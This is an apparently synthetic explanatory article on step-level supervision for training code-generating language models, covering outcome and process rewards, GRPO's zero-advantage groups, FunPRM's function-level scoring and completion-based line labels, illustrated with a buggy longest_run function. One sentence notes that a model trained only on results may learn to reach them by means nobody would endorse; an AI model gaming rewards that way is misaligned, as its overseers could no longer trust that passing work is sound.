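# Step-level supervision of code generation with execution traces and intermediate tests

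## How programs are graded by tests, and what step-level supervision adds

Step-level supervision is a family of methods for training language models to write programs. Developers usually train these models only on whether each finished program passes its tests. Step-level supervision adds judgements about parts of the attempt, such as a line, a block, a function, a step in a plan or one round of repair. These judgements can come from completing and running unfinished code, from compiler messages, from the values that variables take during a run, or from tests of intermediate results. Developers hope that rewarding or penalizing the right parts will help the model learn faster, and learn something even from problems it cannot yet solve.

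The function below illustrates what ordinary grading does. It should return the length of the longest run of equal adjacent items in a list.

```
 1  def longest_run(xs):
 2      best = 0
 3      cur = 1
 4      for i in range(1, len(xs)):
 5          if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
 6              cur += 1
 7              best = max(best, cur)
 8          else:
 9              cur = 1
10      return best
```

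A unit test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a function might be meant to return the length of the longest run of equal items in a list. It correctly returns 2 for [1,1,2] and 3 for [3,3,3]. For [1,2,3] it returns 0, but the right answer is 1 because each item is a run of length one. Only the third of these tests catches the bug.

Researchers grade programs with tests because comparing their text works badly. Programs that look quite different can behave identically, and changing one character can change what a program does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a standard measure of textual overlap gave similar scores to correct and incorrect programs. They built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and reported pass@1,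 the share of problems solved by a single generated program. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs is correct. To estimate it for a problem, one generates n programs, counts the c that pass, and computes 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 this is c/n.

### From test results to a training update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next token (a word or fragment of code). The policy writes several programs for a problem. The training code runs each one against the tests in a sandbox and converts the result into a numerical reward. It adjusts the model's weights to make tokens from higher-scoring programs more likely and tokens from lower-scoring ones less likely.

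An outcome reward is a reward computed from the finished program. The binary version is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, while the pass-share version is the fraction of tests passed. longest_run passes two of the three tests above, so its binary reward is 0 and its pass-share reward is 2/3.

Binary grading is crude, but it works, and any finer signal has to improve on its results. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Amazon that used a model with 106 billion parameters and 29,405 Python problems, many of them from programming contests. The model wrote 64 programs per problem, and each program got a 1 only if it passed all of its tests (up to 50). Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, rose from 68.6 to 75.9 percent. Pass@8 rose much less, from 85.1 to 87.4 percent, so a good part of the gain probably came from the model more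 reliably finding solutions it could already find occasionally.

The update does not use the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than expected, and the main algorithms differ in where they get the expectation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward the program will eventually get. Suppose the prediction stands at 0.3 and falls to 0.05 once the model has written a bad line. In the variant of PPO that looks only one token ahead, the advantage is the change in the prediction, so the tokens of that line share an advantage of −0.25. With an accurate value function, then, PPO already does some credit assignment: it works out which parts of an attempt to reinforce or discourage. (PPO also clips each update, to keep one batch from moving the policy too far.)

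The accuracy is hard to get. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the value network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it difficult to learn a good prediction for all the earlier ones. Its alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation:

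advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight programs passes, the mean reward is 0.125. The passing program's reward is 0.875 above the mean, and each failing program's is 0.125 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives advantages of roughly 2.65 and −0.38. Every token in a program gets that program's advantage, whether it is in the faulty line or in a line that any correct solution would contain.

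### When the whole group fails

If all eight programs fail under a binary reward, every reward is zero, the mean is zero, and each program's advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Generating and testing the eight programs therefore produces no reward-driven change in the model. The same is true when all eight pass, but then the model has less left to learn.

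How often all eight programs fail depends on how hard the problem is. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, and the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the probability is 92 percent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold below which most groups produce no update; for groups of eight, it is a solve rate of about 8 percent. With 64 programs per problem, the two probabilities fall to about 4 and 53 percent, but there are eight times as many programs to generate and test.

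Measurements suggest that the problem is common in mathematics training. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, report that 28 to 45 percent of training was lost to identical rewards across five model sizes. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports identical rewards in 58.77 percent of 16,882 training steps with groups of eight. Both figures include groups in which every answer was right, so they overstate how much training is lost on hard problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) considers only problems where every answer was wrong and finds that a higher share of them goes with lower relative performance (a correlation of −0.86), though a weaker model will also fail more often.

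Several methods work around this problem while keeping the binary reward. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups whose attempts all get the same result and samples new problems until the batch is full. This avoids diluting the batch, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it drops the hardest problems, and spends more attempts on them instead. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and an incorrect one −1. A group in which every attempt fails then changes the model by making all of those attempts less likely. But none of these methods locates the mistake in a program, so if longest_run gets −1, all ten of its lines get −1.

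Partial credit lets a group of failing programs produce an update, but it can reinforce incorrect code. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail, with four passing two of the three tests and four passing one. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update then reinforces longest_run, including its bug, if it is one of the better four. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the general case, in which GRPO with partial credit can give a failed attempt a positive advantage just because the rest of the group did worse.

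Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether the trade-off is worthwhile. They trained three base models with each reward, holding the other settings fixed and sampling 16 programs per problem. With their main model, trained with GRPO, the pass-share reward gave better results early in training. By the end, it was only slightly ahead of the binary reward on pass@1 (40.9 percent against 40.6) and was lower on pass@16 (55.6 against 57.6). With another model, Qwen3-4B, it was lower on pass@1 as well (44.2 against 46.4).

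Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. In one problem, a brute-force solution passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time, while a program with the right approach and a small error passed fewer. To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues had a language model sort failed programs into near misses and wrong approaches. Of 318 groups containing both, 116 had a wrong approach that passed more tests than the best near miss. In 225 of the 392 groups they examined in total, training would have reinforced some wrong approach while discouraging some near miss. These counts are approximate because a model did the sorting, but a separate check also supports the explanation. When no program in the group was fully correct, an update on pass-share rewards barely changed the probability of a known correct solution.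 The pass-share reward gave more feedback without directing training better toward correct programs, a concern that is relevant to every denser reward, including those attached to steps.

### Scoring steps instead of answers

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step in writing or repairing a program. A step is whatever unit receives its own score, and researchers disagree about what that unit should be. The score often comes from a trained model. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a finished program, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the attempt.

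Reward models are also useful outside training. In Best-of-N, a system generates N programs and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. The choice of scorer made a large difference in results from Chen and colleagues. One version of their model solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval with a single program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, picking the one whose tokens were most probable on average under the model solved 44.5 percent, while picking one that passed the benchmark's own tests solved 77.5 percent. Users rarely have those tests, so much of the interest in reward models is in closing the gap between 44.5 and 77.5 percent without them.

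Process supervision for language models developed in mathematics, where the steps are sentences or equations. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first broad comparison, on grade-school word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5 percent of them wrong, against 22.3 percent for one trained to imitate worked solutions. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8 percent of the answer-trained model's contained a mistake, compared with 11.4 percent of the other's, though these figures are rough because the human raters disagreed a good deal. One solution, for example, contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer.

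The reward models that Uesato and colleagues trained make this contrast less clear. The ORM was trained on final answers alone, yet its step-by-step predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77 percent of the time. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to correct answers.

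Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, stopping at the first error in each. The resulting PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities. With Best-of-N, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9 percent when choosing among 100 solutions, compared with 63.8 percent for an ORM. The researchers used the PRM's scores only to pick solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Human labels on that scale are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how later work replaced many of them with labels from sampled continuations, in which a model finishes a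 partial solution several times and the final results determine the label for that part.

Step-level supervision has two main motives. The first is to give the model more feedback from each attempt. Lightman and colleagues observe that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so the position of the first error is much more informative than the fact that another attempt failed. The second is to reward sound work over lucky answers. This matters for safety as well as accuracy, because a model trained only on results may learn to get them by means that nobody would endorse.

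For code, the first motive is usually stronger. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that wrong code is unlikely to pass several unit tests, so checking the intermediate work matters less than in mathematics. It uses line-by-line scores mainly to help the model explore when the final reward is zero. The argument depends on good tests, and tests are often unreliable. If the only test inputs were [1,1,2] and [3,3,3], for example, longest_run would get a perfect score. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends keeping test results as the main reward for code generation and adding process rewards only to make the signal less sparse.

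### Which line is wrong?

Scoring the steps of longest_run requires deciding where it goes wrong, and there is more than one possible answer. Any one of three changes produces the right result for [1,2,3]: changing line 2 to `best = 1`, moving line 7 out of the `if` to the end of the loop body so that `best` is updated on every pass, or changing line 10 to `return max(best, cur)`.

These repairs give different results on short lists. Moving line 7 still gives 0 for a list of one item, because the loop never runs. The changes to lines 2 and 10 fix that case but return 1 for an empty list. The original program correctly returned 0 there because of line 2, which is also the most obvious place to suspect a bug.

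## What counts as a step in a program

Each of the three repairs to longest_run changes a different line. Researchers score lines, but also tokens, blocks, functions, the steps of a written plan and whole rounds of repair. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model broadly enough to cover all these units, as a model that divides an attempt into consecutive spans and gives each span a number. An outcome reward model is the special case with one span. The definition doesn't specify where one span should end and the next begin.

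| Unit | Number in longest_run | What a score would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Token | around 100 | One word or symbol |
| Line | 10 | One statement, or a fragment such as `else:` |
| Block | 4 (function body, loop body, two branches) | The statements under one header |
| Function | 1 | Whether a named piece of code does its job |
| Plan step | 0, unless the model plans first | An intention stated in words |
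| Turn | 1 per attempt | A whole program, written after feedback on the last one |

A useful step should have a meaning of its own, be possible to judge when the model writes it, and occur in manageable numbers. Turns meet all three conditions because each one is a complete attempt that can be tested, but a score for a whole program does not show where the mistake is. Plan steps have a clear meaning, and methods such as CodePRM score them, but a model can implement a good plan badly.

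Tokens are too small to mean much, so methods that reward tokens usually base those rewards on larger units of code. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to write web interface components, scores lines first. A compiler error lowers a line's score by one point, and a language model judge can subtract another 0.1 to 0.3. The method then spreads these penalties over tokens, with less weight farther from the error. Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, use both lines and blocks, altering them and running the resulting code to get labels.

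### The case against lines

Lines are the easiest steps to mark, because every program is already divided into them. In a mathematical derivation, each line usually follows from the ones above it, so a reader can check the lines in order. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that code is different because its logic is nested and interdependent, so scoring every line adds noise and breaks up the syntax. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *FunPRM* and add an objection about cost. longest_run supports some premises of this argument better than others.

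The strongest reason not to treat a line of code as a reasoning step is that its correctness depends on the lines that come after it. Line 2 of `longest_run` is `best = 0`. Given the rest of the function, that line makes the result for `[1,2,3]` wrong, and changing it to `best = 1` corrects that result. But if the model had ended the function with `return max(best, cur) if xs else 0`, the function would be correct for every list with line 2 unchanged. When the model has written only the first two lines, nobody can tell whether `best = 0` is a fault, because that depends on what the model writes eight lines later.

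Programs also do not run in the order they are written. On [1,2,3], line 9 runs twice and lines 6 and 7 never run, yet moving line 7 out of the `if` corrects the result. The fault is then arguably in a line that the failing run never reaches, which is a problem for any method that computes its scores from a run. It matters much less for a method that scores unfinished programs, because the policy writes lines from top to bottom.

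Many lines of a program involve no decision. The problem statement fixes line 1 of longest_run, and line 8 is just `else:`. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how common this is. It started a new step wherever the model had low confidence in its next token, with a threshold that picked out about 2 percent of tokens. Solutions to problems from the practice site LeetCode averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.69 of these steps. Comments made up 19 percent of the tokens but contained 80 percent of the low-confidence points, mostly where the model was planning the code to come. The model apparently makes many of its decisions before it writes the code itself. Low confidence is an imperfect guide to where decisions occur, though. Many functions start a counter at zero, so a model would probably write `best = 0` with high confidence.

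Finally, if a model has to complete each unfinished version of a program eight times to label it, a 200-line program requires 1,600 completions, each with its own test run. This objection is weak for short programs like longest_run, and there are ways around it for long ones. Dai and colleagues, for instance, avoid sampling completions at every line by searching for the line at which completions stop succeeding.

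### Forecasts for single lines

A line can have a useful score without being a reasoning step. The line-level scorer that Dai and colleagues trained predicts whether a partial program can still be completed so that it passes its tests. They describe its labels as a rough estimate of value, the same quantity that PPO's value function predicts. The score after line 2 therefore predicts success from everything the model has written so far and does not rate line 2 by itself.

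On this reading, `best = 0` should barely change the forecast, since many correct programs begin that way. Line 7 would probably lower it, because the update is inside the `if` and later code has to compensate for the gap this leaves. The `else:` line should leave the forecast about the same. Dependence on later lines is no longer an objection in principle, because a forecast averages over the ways the program might continue.

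In practice, estimates of the chance of success are noisy. If the true chance is 50 percent, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The estimates for two neighbouring lines can easily differ by 25 points through luck alone, even if neither line changes the true chance. Dividing a program into more steps produces more of these spurious rises and falls.

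A falling forecast also doesn't prove that the latest line caused the failure. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) examines a similar confusion between prediction and cause in systems that carry out longer programming tasks. Some signals helped predict what the system would do next, or whether the outcome was still uncertain, but measuring which step had caused the result was too expensive to be practical.

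Forecasts can still be useful. Liu and colleagues used theirs while the model was writing, with the scorer choosing among the model's most likely options at each low-confidence token. The share of problems solved rose from 26.3 to 28.0 percent on a LeetCode test set of 175 problems, a gain of only three problems, and from 19.2 to 19.9 percent on LiveCodeBench.

### Functions as steps

Instead of looking for steps in ordinary programs, Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write programs that have them. Their prompt tells it to move separable logic into separate functions, put the high-level functions first, avoid nesting, and begin each function with a docstring, a short description of what it does. Each function is one step. Written in this style, longest_run might look like this:

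```
def longest_run(xs):
    """Return the length of the longest run, or 0 for an empty list."""
    return max(run_lengths(xs), default=0)

def run_lengths(xs):
    """List the length of each run of equal adjacent items, in order."""
    lengths = []
    cur = 1
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
            cur += 1
            lengths.append(cur)
        else:
            cur = 1
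    return lengths
```

This program returns the same result as the original for every list, so it has the same bug, but the code can now be checked against its docstrings. For [3,3,3], `run_lengths` should return [3], but it returns [2,3]. Changing `default=0` to `default=1` would still hide the failure on [1,2,3], as changing line 2 did in the original. The docstrings show that the fault is in the helper, which couldn't be determined when the whole program was one function.

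Using functions as steps has some of the same problems as using lines. Because high-level functions come first, the scorer reads `longest_run` before `run_lengths` exists, so the first step still depends on code the model has not yet written. The helper, `run_lengths`, also has to run before `longest_run` can return. There is still more than one way to fix the bug inside the helper. Functions give the scorer fewer, larger steps, each with a stated purpose, but a score for an unfinished program is still a prediction.

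FunPRM scores each function in a program with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model takes as input the problem and the program up to the end of that function, and outputs a plus or a minus. The function's score is p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻), where p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for plus and minus. The program's score is the average of its functions' scores.

Averaging the step scores can let a promising start outweigh a bad final function, even though only the last score is for the complete program. A program whose steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.7 and beats one whose three steps all score 0.65. The second program would win if the system used the lowest score, as Liu and colleagues do, or the product, as Lightman and colleagues did in mathematics.

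### Correcting the labels for unfinished programs

FunPRM initially labels each unfinished program with the share of its sampled completions that pass the tests. Sampling makes these labels noisy. The labels for finished programs come directly from the tests and are much more reliable, so Zhang and colleagues use them to adjust the noisy labels while training the scorer.

Each noisy label has its own adjustable offset. The corrected label is the original plus the offset, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Training then repeats three operations:

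1. The scorer takes one training step on unfinished programs, using the corrected labels. If φ stands for its weights, η for the size of the step and L₁ for its error on those labels, the new weights are φ′ = φ − η∇L₁(φ).
2. The scorer with weights φ′ rates finished programs. Comparing its ratings with the test results gives a second error, L₂(φ′).
3. The offsets influenced L₁, and therefore φ′ and L₂. The training code works out how a small change in each offset would affect L₂, and moves the offset in the direction that reduces it.

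The exact calculation in the last operation needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. FunPRM approximates them by shifting the weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the results. With squared error, an unfinished program's label rises if a change in the weights that improves the ratings of finished programs would also raise that program's rating, and falls if the change would lower it.

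Suppose a sound beginning gets a label of 0.25 because only two of its eight completions passed. If the scorer also underrates correct finished programs with similar code, the correction will tend to raise the label. The correction assumes that the scorer treats unfinished and finished programs alike. It also pulls the labels toward values that help the scorer rate finished programs. Those values suit Best-of-N but may differ from the true chance of completing the program. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the scorer chose programs but did not check the corrected labels.

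### How much the function steps add

The main experiment used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, at high reasoning effort on 131 LiveCodeBench problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight programs and a scorer picked one. The line-based comparison was Skywork-PRM, a publicly available reward model for mathematics and code.

| Method | Unit scored | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no selection | none | 77.1 |
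| Skywork-PRM | line | 78.1 |
| ORM | finished program | 79.4 |
| FunPRM without function steps | finished program | 80.1 |
| FunPRM without label correction | function | 80.2 |
| FunPRM | function | 80.9 |

One problem is worth 0.76 points, so these differences are tiny. The results by difficulty imply that the ORM solved 104 problems, FunPRM solved 106, and both reduced versions of FunPRM solved 105, with scores that differ only in rounding. The Skywork-PRM figure is slightly uncertain because its results by difficulty average to 77.5 rather than 78.1. Even if the ORM and FunPRM disagreed on only two problems, chance alone would favour FunPRM on both a quarter of the time.

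The version without function steps is also an outcome scorer, but it outputs a plus or a minus, whereas the ORM produces its score through a separate output layer. This version solved one more problem than the ORM, and adding function steps gained one more. Even if these differences are real, only half of FunPRM's two-problem lead over the ORM comes from its choice of step.

Results from an earlier version of the method add to the uncertainty. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 79.4 for the ORM, 80.2 without label correction and 80.9 for the full method. That version used a smaller scorer with 3 billion parameters, built differently, and only four programs per problem. The match could be a coincidence, since every result is a count out of 131, but it makes it hard to tell what the larger scorer and the extra programs contributed.

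Results with weaker models are more encouraging. These cover 454 LiveCodeBench problems, again with eight programs for each:

| Model writing the programs | No selection | ORM | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.1 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 16.9 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 19.6 |

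FunPRM's lead over the ORM ranges from 0.9 to 2.7 points, or about 4 to 12 problems. It also led for all four models on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use many software libraries, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. A lead in every comparison is harder to attribute to chance than a difference of two problems out of 131.

The same table is evidence against dismissing lines altogether. Skywork-PRM, which scores lines, beat the ORM for three of the four models. But it also had different training data from FunPRM and started from a general language model rather than one specialized in code. Isolating the effect of the step would require training the same scorer on the same programs, split into lines in one run and functions in another. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, and few public models are available for others to try it with. In September 2026, *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) identified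 only two step-level reward models for code. Neither had all three of released weights, a declared licence and evidence that it worked on completing functions, so the paper's experiments used a mathematics reward model on Python code.

A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues do not say whether all the scorers chose from the same programs. FunPRM needs programs written with its special prompt. If the ORM and Skywork-PRM ranked programs from an ordinary prompt, some of FunPRM's improvement may come from the prompt producing better programs. The reported results do not include a baseline that picks one of the function-style programs at random, which would have shown how much the prompt contributed.

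Later work from the same laboratory suggests that a selection method's score depends on the set of candidate programs. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, used the same 131 problems with four programs each from o4-mini. Skywork-PRM scored 74.1 percent, four points lower than in the FunPRM experiment, and that difference is more than twice FunPRM's lead over the ORM. A small judge that compared finished programs in pairs, without scoring any steps, reached 81.7 percent, one problem more than FunPRM. The two experiments differ in too many ways to rank the methods, but a method can evidently select programs well without step scores.

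Splitting a program by function also gives only one step when the model writes a single function. On harder problems, o4-mini generally wrote more functions, but it solved some hard ones with just one, and for those FunPRM works as an outcome scorer. FunPRM also improved results on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Solutions to these problems typically have one function, so the benefit probably came mostly from judging whole programs.

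### Testing each function separately

Functions, unlike lines, can have their own tests. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace forecasts with direct checks. A language model splits a reference solution into functions and writes tests for each one. The policy then writes its own versions of the functions. To label one of these versions, the system swaps it into the reference solution, where every other function is correct, and runs the tests for that function.

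The `run_lengths` function above shows how this can be more informative than testing the whole program. It should return [2,1] for [1,1,2], [3] for [3,3,3] and [1,1,1] for [1,2,3], but it returns [2], [2,3] and an empty list. It fails on all three inputs, although the complete program gives the right answer on two of them.

To check whether the labels identified real faults, Nechnech and colleagues took failed programs that contained both passing and failing functions. Replacing the failing functions with reference versions repaired 74.9 percent of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9 percent, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2 percent. This is much better evidence of where a mistake is than a drop in the predicted chance of success.

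The effect on training was smaller. Adding function labels to a method that learned only from whole-program results raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 11.5 to 12.8 percent on the hard part of BigCodeBench. That is about two problems out of 148, although the improvement appeared in three training runs. The improvement disappeared when the researchers also used function labels for programs with only one labelled function. In those programs, the function's label mostly repeats the result for the whole program.

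The method also excludes many of the problems for which finer feedback would be most useful. Of the 25,443 problems in TACO, one of the two training collections, only 5,832 required a function in a form the system could use. The language model produced a working split for 2,559 of those. None came from the two hardest categories, where a policy is most likely to fail every attempt and so learn nothing from a binary reward.

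## Labelling unfinished programs by completing them and running the tests

Testing functions separately requires a reference solution in a suitable form, which few hard problems have. Completion labels, which FunPRM uses for its unfinished programs, require only the tests for the whole program. A model finishes the program several times, and the test results determine the label.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, applied this idea to mathematics and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The label comes in two versions, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls soft and hard estimation. If c of K completions pass every test, then

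soft label = c / K

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

If a model completes the first seven lines of longest_run eight times and two of the resulting programs pass the tests, the soft label for those seven lines is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

The soft and hard labels estimate different probabilities of success. Let q be the probability that a single completion passes. The soft label equals q on average. With K completions, the hard label is positive with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, which is the model's pass@K when it starts from that prefix. If q is 5 percent, the hard label for the same prefix is positive 34 percent of the time with 8 completions, 64 percent with 20 and 99 percent with 100.

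More completions don't always make hard labels better. Shao and colleagues compared their labels with human judgements of 160 steps in grade-school problems. Agreement for hard labels reached 86 percent with four completions and then fell. They attributed the fall to false positives, because given enough attempts, some completions reach the right answer from a bad step. Soft labels kept improving as the number of completions grew.

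Soft labels have sampling error instead. A label of 0.25 can come from 2 passes in 8 completions or 8 in 32, but the standard error is about 15 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) objects that training usually treats the ratio as the true probability, and recommends treating the label as a count of successes. If the number of completions, K, is fixed and the scorer outputs a single probability, both approaches lead to the same best prediction. The count helps when K varies or when the scorer also estimates how reliable its prediction is.

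Experiments in mathematics have given mixed results on whether soft or hard labels train a better scorer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, found that a scorer trained on soft labels classified steps correctly 70.1 percent of the time, against 63.3 percent with hard labels. Shao and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, saw little difference at first, but hard labels were clearly better after they discarded the examples where a language model judge disagreed with the label about the position of the error. The choice may matter less than how noisy the labels are to begin with.

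### A forecast for one particular model

A completion label depends on the model that writes the completions. Suppose the tests for longest_run also include a list of one item and an empty list. The first nine lines can still become a correct program, but only with an unusual ending such as `return max(best, cur) if xs else 0`. The prefix's label will be near 0 if the model nearly always writes `return best` at this point, but it might be 0.5 with a model that writes a correct ending more often.

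The label also changes as the model learns. A prefix that the model could not complete correctly early in training may be easy to complete later, so a scorer trained on old labels gradually goes out of date.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and that predicting eventual success does not do this. Their experiments show that the difference matters. They trained scorers on labels from three sources and tested them on two tasks. The first task was to choose among eight answers to each problem, and the second was to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there was none. The score for the second task is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones.

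| Source of labels | Training examples | Correct answers chosen (%) | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The ranking of the three scorers reverses between choosing answers and finding errors. The scorers differed only slightly at choosing answers, and a simple majority vote did better than all of them, at 66.2 percent. Human labels gave much better results at finding errors, with less than a third of the data.

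Some of this weakness is specific to mathematics, where flawed work passes the final check more easily than in code. But a model writing code has more ways to compensate legitimately for an earlier choice, as the unusual return line does for `best = 0`. A high label for a prefix is therefore still weak evidence that each of its lines is sound.

### An early trial on code

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, independently developed much the same method as Shao and colleagues and tested it on code. They called it model-induced process supervision (MiPS). They treated each line as a step and labelled it with the share of completions that passed the tests.

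The code experiment used 384 MBPP problems to train the scorer and 500 to test it. Google's PaLM 2-S wrote 32 programs for each training problem, averaging seven lines each, and then completed each prefix 32 times. That comes to roughly 7,000 completions per training problem, for programs shorter than longest_run.

Wang and colleagues compared the resulting scorer with one trained only on whether finished programs passed. They generated extra programs to train the second scorer, so that it would not do worse merely for lack of data. They scored each program by converting each line's predicted probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and summing these over either all lines or only the last three. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

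| Model writing the programs | No selection | Finished-program scorer | Line scorer, all lines | Line scorer, last three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 41.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| PaLM 2-L | 42.4 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement for PaLM 2-S comes from using any trained scorer. Line labels add one point, or five problems, and only when the early lines are ignored. The published gain, which uses a different way of combining the scores, is 0.92 points. The choice of three lines came from trying one to five, apparently on the same test problems, which would slightly inflate the result. The scorer was trained only on programs by PaLM 2-S but still worked on programs by two other models.

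Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from early lines to noise, since it is hard to estimate whether a program that has barely begun will succeed. Early scores are also forecasts over many possible continuations, whereas the scorer has to rank one finished program. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. For scorers trained on completions, the last step's score worked better than the product or minimum of all the scores, but the product and minimum worked better for scorers trained on labels from people or a language model judge.

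In all of their experiments, Wang and colleagues selected better programs with the line scorer's last score alone than with the scorer trained on finished programs. This makes it less certain that scoring steps was what helped. The unfinished programs may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied, which made the scorer better at rating whole programs.

### A binary search for the failing line

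Dai and colleagues use hard labels, with +1 for a prefix that the policy can complete and −1 for one that it cannot. To avoid testing every line, they borrow a binary search that Luo and colleagues devised for mathematics. For a program of T lines, it works as follows:

1. Start with the range from line 1 to line T.
2. Find the middle line of the range, m, rounding down. Keep lines 1 to m and let the policy complete them up to K times, stopping as soon as one program passes all the tests.
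3. If a program passed, continue with the lines after m. If none did, record m as the failure point and continue with the lines before m.
4. When no lines are left in the range, give +1 to every line before the last recorded failure point and −1 to that line and everything after it. If there was no failure, every line gets +1.

Here is the search on longest_run, with the two short lists among the tests and a policy that finds a working completion whenever one exists:

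| Range | Middle line | Prefix ends with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5 | `if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:` | Completed |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | `else:` | Completed |
| 9 to 10 | 9 | `cur = 1` | Completed |
| 10 | 10 | `return best` | Not completed |

The unusual return line rescues the first three prefixes. Nothing added after `return best` can change what the function returns, so line 10 gets −1 and the other nine lines get +1. (Python would accept a second definition of `longest_run` further down, which would replace the first, but models rarely write one.)

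Changing line 10 is one possible repair, so the result is defensible. But most correct versions of this function would also end with `return best`, and line 7, where many programmers would make the repair, gets +1. The search finds the last point at which later code could still repair the program, which often comes well after the decision that made the repair necessary.

The search is logically sound if the completions are reliable. If some ending turns lines 1 to 9 into a correct program, then line 9 followed by that ending does the same for lines 1 to 8. So every prefix that ends before the true failure point can be completed into a correct program, and no later prefix can. With 20 completions per prefix, the search needs at most 80 completions for longest_run instead of 200, and at most 160 for a 200-line program instead of 4,000.

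### When every completion misses

Luo and colleagues assume no false positives or false negatives, which doesn't hold for a real policy. Suppose 5 percent of completions succeed from some prefix. The chance that 20 completions all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. When they all fail, the search moves to earlier lines and never checks the later ones, so every later prefix also gets −1. If this happens at line 5 of longest_run, at least six lines get −1, though the policy could have completed the prefixes for five of them.

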